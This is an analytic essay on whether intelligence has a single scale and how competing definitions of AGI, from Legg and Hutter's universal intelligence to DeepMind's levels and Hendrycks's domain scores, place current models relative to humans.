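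### Shifting standards and arbitrary weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who doubts that AI will progress from narrow to human-level to superhuman. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Chatbots already surpass people at some tasks while failing at others that most adults find basic, such as counting, and Schneider calls such systems "savant systems". To turn them into strict AGI, developers would have to fix every weakness and also make the chatbots worse at the tasks where they surpass people. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

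Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that uneven abilities don't by themselves refute a single scale. A system could reach human level overall if its strengths made up for its weaknesses, just as climbers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark on the way to the top. But they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, because nobody can say how much of one ability makes up for a lack of another.

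They also object to using people as the standard. The standard shifts, since mastery of chess counted as a pinnacle of intellect until a machine achieved it. It is vague, because people and machines have different strengths. It is also arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling, so they could equally serve as the standard. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and it would be unfair to judge their intelligence by how poorly they echolocate compared with dolphins.

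These complaints about where to mark human level are reasonable, but they are weaker objections to the scale itself. Sea level is an arbitrary place to start measuring height, but mountains keep the same order if we start somewhere else. A shifting standard is also not always a sign of bad faith. Many people believed that only a generally intelligent system could play chess well. Deep Blue proved them wrong, so it was sensible to drop chess as a test.

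The objection about weighting is more serious because the choice of weights can change how systems rank. Suppose system A scores 90 on one ability and 30 on another, while system B scores 60 and 55. With equal weights, A ranks higher. If the first ability counts for 40% and the second for 60%, B ranks higher. System C, which is better than both of them at both abilities, ranks first whatever the weights.

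| System | First ability | Second ability | Average with equal weights | Average with 40/60 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 54 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 57.5 | 57 |
| C | 95 | 60 | 77.5 | 74 |

A beats B whenever the first ability counts for more than about 45% of the total, and we can't determine from A or B whether it should. The method of combining scores also matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a scheme in which serious incompetence at an important task pulls down the total, however well the system does elsewhere. Multiplying the two scores has this effect, giving A 2,700 and B 3,300, so B wins even though both abilities count equally.

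C beats A under any weights because it leads by 5 points on the first ability and 30 on the second, so its average lead is between 5 and 30. C also wins if we multiply the scores, or use any other rule under which doing better at either ability raises the total. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because only some pairs have a definite ranking.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right that there is no complete ranking, but their argument is compatible with many comparisons. They make one themselves when they grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

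*On the Measure of a Model* proposes measuring breadth instead, and defines a model's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks. This definition doesn't assume that any one trait causes the performance, but the distribution is another set of weights, so we still have to choose between A and B. An average can also hide large differences, since a model that fails only on trivial tasks could score the same as one that fails only on the hardest.

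To separate such cases, the paper adds a second measure, which rates a model as more general when its successes are spread across a narrower range of difficulty. But a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets a generality score of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets about 1.2, even though the second model can do everything the first can and more. The measure therefore can't be the missing scale of intelligence, though it may be useful for judging how predictable a model is.

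### A formula with built-in weights

The most exact attempt to give every possible system one number is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind. He and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to the definition that Chilson and Schwitzgebel use. The difference is that Legg and Hutter propose a principle for choosing the weights. An agent's universal intelligence is

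Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment μ is any computable rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

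Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes 3 bits has a weight of 1/8 and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but hardly anyone would call that the better answer.

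Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess contributes little to the total and Deep Blue does badly in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter add that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

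Nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, acknowledges that the measure is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure could still be the right definition of intelligence even though its exact scores can't be calculated.

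A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a programming language with a built-in command for chess, the shortest description of chess is a single word. The formula therefore requires a choice of reference machine, which serves as the language. Switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a constant, since the new machine can run a translator first. That constant hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long strings, but this formula uses length as an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

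For example, suppose one agent earns 0.2 in a maze and 0.9 in a trading game, while another earns 0.6 and 0.1. If the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the trading game 6, the first agent's total over these two environments is 0.039 and the second agent's is 0.077. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the totals are 0.116 and 0.022, so the first agent now scores higher.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how strongly a universal intelligence score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible universal intelligence if it and the measure use the same reference machine. They describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment 99% of the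 weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also prove that a machine can be chosen to bring the score of an agent that does nothing as close to the maximum as desired. They conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

A defender can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to base a definition on how easily machines can simulate one another, but his calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that need only a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, but then someone has to choose the ordinary machine.

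Even with a natural machine, the measure would put oddly heavy weight on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. Many of the tasks people associate with intelligence, such as running a company or raising a child, surely take more than that to describe.

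Leike and Hutter also prove that if every computable environment counts, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. This limits the argument from system C. If two agents behave differently, there is a first situation in which they choose different actions. Some environment leads to that situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second agent nothing, while another environment does the opposite.

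"Better at everything" can therefore only mean better at every task on a limited list. This matters less for the prediction of AGI than it may seem, because definitions of AGI refer to tasks that people do, and nobody needs a system to succeed in an environment designed to make it fail.

### Whether people are general

LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. In December 2025, he said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He used chess as an example. A good player has to explore a huge tree of possible moves, and people lack the memory and speed to do this well.

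Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and foundation models both approximately meet this description. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

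LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting well in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. They argue that people have neither, because limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult.

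The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. For example, four coin tosses can come out in 16 ways, and any rule for guessing the fourth toss from the first three is right in exactly 8 of them.

That argument is sound, but it proves less than it appears to because the theorem gives equal weight to every possible sequence, including those without any pattern. The real world has many patterns, so a method that exploits them can do well at almost everything people care about. Likewise, it isn't a serious limitation that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, because most of the rest are random tables that nobody would want to learn.

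Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also weak. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, but somebody would have to write the programs. Hassabis still needs to explain how people learn so much in one lifetime.

His point about invention seems to me the best argument on either side, because it concerns what people have done. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address. That range is very wide if it includes developing airliners and quantum physics.

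Neither man's position requires a single scale. They disagree about how many tasks people can learn, and someone could side with Hassabis and still have no way to rank systems A and B. Chess is a poor example for an opponent of scales, because players have numerical ratings, and Carlsen and the best programs can both be placed on that scale. The example also shows that human ability can be far from the top of a scale, which weakens the assumption that AI will level off once it matches people.

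The two men's positions on generality also don't determine their views on scaling. At Davos in January 2026, both doubted that today's language models were a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

LeCun's definition of intelligence illustrates the weighting problem. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he suggests that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and skill don't count. By this standard, he says, current language models aren't intelligent. Someone who gives more weight to what a system can already do would rank the same models above most people in many subjects.

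Eric Drexler, in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, traces such disagreements to two meanings of "intelligence". We call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. Learning and doing go together in people, so it seldom matters which one we mean, but in AI they are usually separate. Developers train a model before releasing it, and the released model may do a great deal while learning nothing lasting from its work. LeCun and his opponents could agree on what a model can learn and do, and still disagree about how intelligent it is.

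### Strength, chimpanzees and large gaps

The blogger Scott Alexander defends ordinary talk of intelligence in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares intelligence to physical strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many separate claims, such as that Tyson would lift more weight, grip harder and win at boxing, and it doesn't require some pure essence of strength. We can bundle these claims because they are nearly always true or false together.

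The shorthand stops working when the people are too similar. If Tyson is the better boxer and Arnold Schwarzenegger lifts more, the question of who is stronger may have no answer. Alexander thinks the same may be true of whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, though Einstein was certainly smarter than a toddler.

He supports the comparison with two correlations. Verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76, only slightly higher, even though the hands are far more alike than verbal and mathematics tests. He says he would give up the concept of "strength" as worthless if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither had anything to do with winning fights.

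A correlation of 0.72 between mathematical and verbal scores still leaves many exceptions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better of two random test-takers at mathematics is also better at verbal questions about three times in four. The chance rises to about 93% if one leads in mathematics by two standard deviations, and to over 99% with a lead of four. This is roughly why a single scale can reliably compare Einstein with a toddler even if it is useless for comparing near equals.

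However, that calculation is about people, whose abilities are correlated for known reasons such as health, schooling and age. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that correlations within one species needn't hold for anything else, so a high IQ score doesn't show that a language model is broadly intelligent. The comparison with strength has the same limit. A forklift can lift far more than Tyson, but it can't throw a punch, and its lifting capacity doesn't predict how it would do in a wrestling match.

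Alexander expects a single scale to work better for intelligence than for strength, because he thinks animals and AI models learn in much the same way. He describes both as large neural networks with a fairly clever arrangement, and says that a bigger network with more training does better at many tasks at once. GPT-4 beat GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT, and people would beat chimpanzees and cows on both. If he is right, abilities should stay loosely correlated in both people and models, even though no one designed them to be. The correlations among models fit his explanation, but they also fit several others.

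In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, agree with critics that a single number can't express intelligence. They also accept that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power. But they see no reason why the limits should happen to lie near human ability. They point out that people are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that human intelligence put people on the moon despite its many limitations.

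As Alexander notes, people aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, so the chimpanzee example isn't quite a case like system C. The gap in intelligence seems obvious because most people care much more about the abilities behind language, science and technology than about the few where chimpanzees do well. Part of the gap in achievements also comes from knowledge that people have built up over thousands of years.

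I don't think this ruins the argument, because the right weights often depend on the question. If the question is which species can decide the other's future, planning and toolmaking count for a lot and climbing for very little. If a company wants to replace its accountants, echolocation is irrelevant. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they describe general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. Their case against a natural set of weights holds for intelligence in the abstract, but it gets weaker as the purpose becomes more specific.

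### What scaling can do without a single scale

Someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence can argue that models have risen from far below human level to near it, that scaling drives the rise, and that a little more scaling will take them past it. Without a single scale, the prediction has to be argued separately for each ability. Excellent results in mathematics would then support predictions about other abilities only to the extent that we have evidence that the abilities improve together.

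The same caution applies to failures. Researchers can alter a photograph of a strawberry so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier labels it a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that critics who take such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing are relying on a single scale, on which a mistake no person would make puts the system far below people. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggest that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People are also fooled by optical illusions, and nobody considers that a sign of low general intelligence. The classifier's errors still reveal a weakness, but how much a weakness matters depends on what the system is for.

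None of this shows that AI will stop below human level. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, yet *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reports that he expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is in some ways more ambitious. They define it as AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They want AI to specialise because a system that concentrates its resources on fewer tasks can usually do them better.

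Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more doubtful, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. They may be right, but this doesn't follow from their view that intelligence has many dimensions. Suppose a person scores 60 on one ability and 70 on another, on scales with no upper limit, and a model scores 90 and 30. If each new generation adds 15 points to the model's first ability and 10 to its second, the fifth new generation will score 165 and 80. Its abilities will then be more uneven than before, but it will beat the person at both.

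With different numbers, the person always stays ahead on the second ability. If the model gains 20 points on it in the next generation, then 10, then 5, with each gain half the last, its score approaches 70 but never passes it, however high the first score goes. Both outcomes are compatible with everything Chilson and Schwitzgebel say about intelligence. Telling them apart requires knowing how the model's weakest important ability changes with scale, which an average over many benchmarks can hide.

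## Where human-level intelligence would lie on such a scale

Even if intelligence had a single scale, someone would still have to decide where human level lies on it. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-authored, points out that this leaves open which tasks and which people. A definition also needs a rule about failures, since a system can do most tasks very well and the rest very badly.

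### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind place AI systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The table lists their five performance levels above "No AI", with a narrow system at each level and the idea of AGI that they think fits a general system at that level.

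| Level | Standard | Narrow example | Matching idea of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | The 2023 claim that chatbots were already AGI |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Legg's definition and many others |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | – |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | OpenAI's charter |
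| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Superintelligence |

In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. It was competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at most other tasks.

From the Competent level up, the percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. If one adult in ten can program, the median programmer programs better than 95% of all adults. "Competent" is therefore a higher standard than it sounds. A system that matched the median programmer, translator, chemist and tax accountant would have a range of skills that probably no individual has.

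A Competent AGI has to reach this standard on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, because people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. Yet they also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a system could fail a few such tasks and still reach the standard on most cognitive tasks.

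*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, proposes five levels of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, adds that nobody has set a procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks behind them. Someone who disliked a verdict could therefore still dispute the test.

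*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, is more specific about measurement. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give private tests of each faculty to an AI system and, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty, without combining the ten percentages into an overall score.

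Burnell and colleagues haven't scored a real system, and they think existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are too sparse for that. In the possible profiles they describe, a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work, and one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings.

Most people would fail that second standard. If people's scores on the faculties follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, roughly as scores on mental tests do, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which about one person in 100,000 would match. People have uneven profiles too, though usually much less extreme ones than AI models. For example, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific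 American that young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

### Ten domains and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does add up a total score across a list of abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests draw on. This theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

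Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100. They divided each ability's points among narrower tasks, which anyone can grade by hand. The 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, include 4 for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
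|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model earned a point for storing long-term memories, which a grader might test by asking for a shopping list from an earlier conversation. Both also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding false statements when recalling what they know. The table stops at GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used it for a frontier model's scores.

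The tasks GPT-5 can't yet do may be far harder than the ones it can, so its total of 57% doesn't mean that it is a little over halfway to human level. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, which a typical graduate hasn't done. They give no scores for actual people, and Burnell and colleagues complain that efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

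The total also depends on which abilities the list leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the weight. A model with full marks in every other domain and none in that one would score 50%.

Researchers also disagree about whether workarounds such as tools should count toward a model's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength hides a weakness. A model can keep a whole project in its working memory because it can't store anything permanently, or search the web because it can't trust its own recall. They think such workarounds make a model look more general than it is and fail on work that builds up over weeks. Burnell and colleagues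 would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, however it gets its results. A chatbot that saved notes to a file and consulted them later could therefore do well on their memory tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues might still consider its memory defective.

### Definitions based on economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues like that this definition concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it, and that it offers economic value as a possible yardstick. But some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. The definition also seems to require companies to put the system to work, which laws or customers might prevent even if the system were capable enough.

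Measuring AI by its contribution to valuable work also makes the result depend on prices. If AI made translation almost free, translation would account for a smaller share of the economy, and AI's measured contribution would fall even though no model had become worse. Using a fixed list of jobs, valued at a single year's prices, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the year.

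Economic definitions can also be much narrower than the charter's. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone also earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Such systems could arrive before or after AGI as they define it.

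### How the rule of combination decides the verdict

Suppose that system A scores 90 in eight domains and 10 in the other two, while system B scores 60 in all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 74 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 58 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 35 | 60 |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 |
| Share of domains with a score of at least 80 | 80% | 0% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a low score reduces it more than it reduces the ordinary mean. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and a low score reduces it even more. System A is ahead on the ordinary mean and on the share of domains above 80, but behind on the other three rules.

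The right rule depends partly on how the work uses the abilities. Each score can be treated as a percentage chance of success. If every task draws on just one domain, and all the domains come up equally often, system A completes 74% of its tasks and system B completes 60%. If every task needs all ten domains and the chances are independent, system A completes about 0.4% (0.9⁸ × 0.1²) and system B about 0.6%. Real work lies between these extremes, which is a reason to doubt any single rule.

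Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary mean with equal weights to reward breadth. They present the total as a convenience and warn that it could mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. Reynolds (2025) raises the same objection in *From Checklists to Clusters*, noting that 90% on speed adds 9 points to the total even if the system can't retain anything new.

How the domain scores are combined matters less to the paper's definition of AGI than to its measure of progress. No domain can earn more than 10 points, so superhuman mathematics can't make up for missing memory, and a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain. All the means and the minimum give the same result for such a system, but they give different results for one like GPT-5, which hasn't reached 100%.

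Morris and colleagues instead require a system to meet a minimum standard on most tasks. The system can fail completely at the rest, which they defend by arguing that broad but imperfect ability is already important. OpenAI's charter also refers to "most", but of economically valuable work. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets the strictest rule, under which an agent reaches a level only if its worst result in every family of tests, such as reasoning or memory, passes the threshold. This rule suits safety-critical work, where a single weakness can be disastrous.

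*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages Hendrycks and colleagues' scores in several ways, using a slightly different total of 58 for GPT-5. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 and its harmonic mean is 0. Fourati prefers averaging the results across the whole range of means from harmonic to arithmetic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7.

The score of 16 is an artefact of how Fourati handled a zero. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so he replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with one millionth of full marks. Had he used 1% instead, the result would have been 39. But his broader point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on that choice. He also imagined a successor whose only improvement was a rise from 0 to 30 in memory storage. Its ordinary mean is 61, 3 points higher than GPT-5's, while its geometric mean rises from 16 to 55. Someone using the geometric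 mean could see little progress for years and then a leap, even if the underlying ability had improved only modestly.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that today's language models are already AGI. Daily Nous quotes them as writing that "by reasonable standards" we have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

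Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their case in an article for the university. Chen and his co-authors take general intelligence to mean breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with real depth in each. They deny that it requires perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of thinking, since no person is perfect or can do every cognitive task. They then assess evidence in three tiers, much as we judge other people:

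- The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors credit current models with the first two tiers only, and note that few people reach this one.

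They also answer the objections that models state falsehoods and lack bodies. They reply that people have false memories and biases too, and that nobody thought the physicist Stephen Hawking less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

The Turing test is the weakest part of this evidence. Morris and colleagues had already dismissed it as a measure of AGI because it often shows how easy people are to fool. The expert tier is more impressive, but it shares a problem with all examinations designed for people. A person who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember what happened yesterday, so examiners don't need to test that ability in people, but they do need to test it in a language model.

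Chen and his co-authors complain that industry leaders demand instant learning or perfect reliability, which we don't expect of individual people. That is a fair reply to some critics, but less so to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose memory tests measure things nearly everyone can do. A defender could answer that a person with severe amnesia would fail the same tests and might still be highly intelligent. That answer addresses whether the system is intelligent, but it doesn't help an employer who needs to replace a worker who learns on the job.

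The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), published a few days after the *Nature* piece, raises a related objection. It argues that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and that the main problem is the question they ask. The slip matters because the two terms suggest different things. Nobody would expect an artificial ape to transform the economy, even if apes have general intelligence.

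Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a similar claim in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster, but ENIAC was already general, and they thought the same was true of the chatbots. Morris and colleagues replied that generality has to come with performance, since a model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't yet general enough. The comparison also makes generality look more definite than it is, because ENIAC could loop and branch, which its predecessors couldn't, while no single feature makes a chatbot general.

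Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, rejected the label for a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Expansión reported in September 2026. Morris and colleagues cite his earlier definition, which requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. In 2022 he proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. AI has come close to passing at least the last test. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many formalised in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The kitchen test needs a robot, so someone who excludes physical tasks would reject it.

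Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 57% for GPT-5 therefore conflicts less than it appears to with Chen's claim that current models are AGI. Both sides accept that the models have great strengths and serious gaps. They disagree about whether a system with those gaps should be called AGI, and no further test result could settle that.

### One path and several dates

A simple example shows how AI could surpass people without ever having a normal person's mix of abilities, which is Schneider's point about strict AGI. It also shows how much the date of AGI can depend on how AGI is defined.

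Suppose human level is 100 in each of ten domains and scores have no upper limit. A model starts at 80 in eight domains and 10 in the other two, and gains 10 points a year in every domain.

| Rule for AGI | Years until the model satisfies it | Score in the eight strong domains | Score in the two weak domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human level in most domains | 2 | 100 | 30 |
| Arithmetic mean of 100 | 3.4 | 114 | 44 |
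| Geometric mean of 100 | 3.9 | 119 | 49 |
| Human level in every domain | 9 | 170 | 100 |

The four dates are up to seven years apart, even though everyone is watching the same model and agrees on every score. The model never has a human profile. After four years, its average score is higher than people's, but it is still at half their level in two domains. By the time both of those domains reach human level, it is far ahead of people in the other eight.

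"AGI" therefore refers to several events, and Morris and colleagues' table places existing definitions at levels from Emerging to Exceptional. Each event is also hard to date because test scores are uncertain. Burnell and colleagues give three reasons for this uncertainty. Tests vary in quality, they may not isolate the ability they are meant to measure, and a model can give different answers to the same question. A system near a threshold could pass one week and fail the next, so even under a precise definition, AGI would arrive over a period rather than on a single day.

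This doesn't refute the prediction that scaling leads to AGI, but anyone who makes it has to say which event they mean. Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum of machine intelligence that extends past human level. They suggest that if progress keeps accelerating, the result may be better described as a series of transformative changes than as one great step.

The events could still come so close together that the differences hardly mattered. If the two weak domains in the example gained 40 points a year instead of 10, they would reach human level after two and a quarter years, and the model would satisfy all four rules within about three months of one another. If they stopped improving at 50, the model would satisfy the first three rules within about four years but would never satisfy the last.

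## Abilities that scaling may not supply

AGI may require an ability that scaling doesn't provide, even if scaling improves everything researchers measure. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that models can't learn new skills efficiently. Yann LeCun thinks they don't understand how the physical world works. Ilya Sutskever emphasised in his November 2025 interview that models generalise much worse than people, and Gary Marcus stresses that they are unreliable.

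### Learning from few examples

People can learn a great deal from little practice. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a learner driver with Waymo's self-driving software. Its writer passed the driving test after the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires. Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, but still sometimes drives in circles.

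The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* estimates how much faster people learn than AI does. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft II, first imitated recorded human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. Even an imaginary professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, and so would have learned more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar. The post argues that scaling can't make up the difference because most skills don't come with that much data. For example, therapists seldom record their sessions, and companies negotiate in private.

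These comparisons are a little unfair to machines because they include all of the program's practice but leave out the evolution that shaped the human brain and the years a learner driver has already spent seeing and moving. AlphaStar and Waymo's software also aren't language models, which can learn some new tasks from a few examples once trained. For AGI, the relevant measure is how efficiently the trained model learns something new.

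In 2019, Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On his view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can get a machine to almost any level at one task with enough data or programming. If two students start with equally little Spanish, and one becomes fluent after 500 hours and the other after 1,000, the first has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense, although they now speak equally well.

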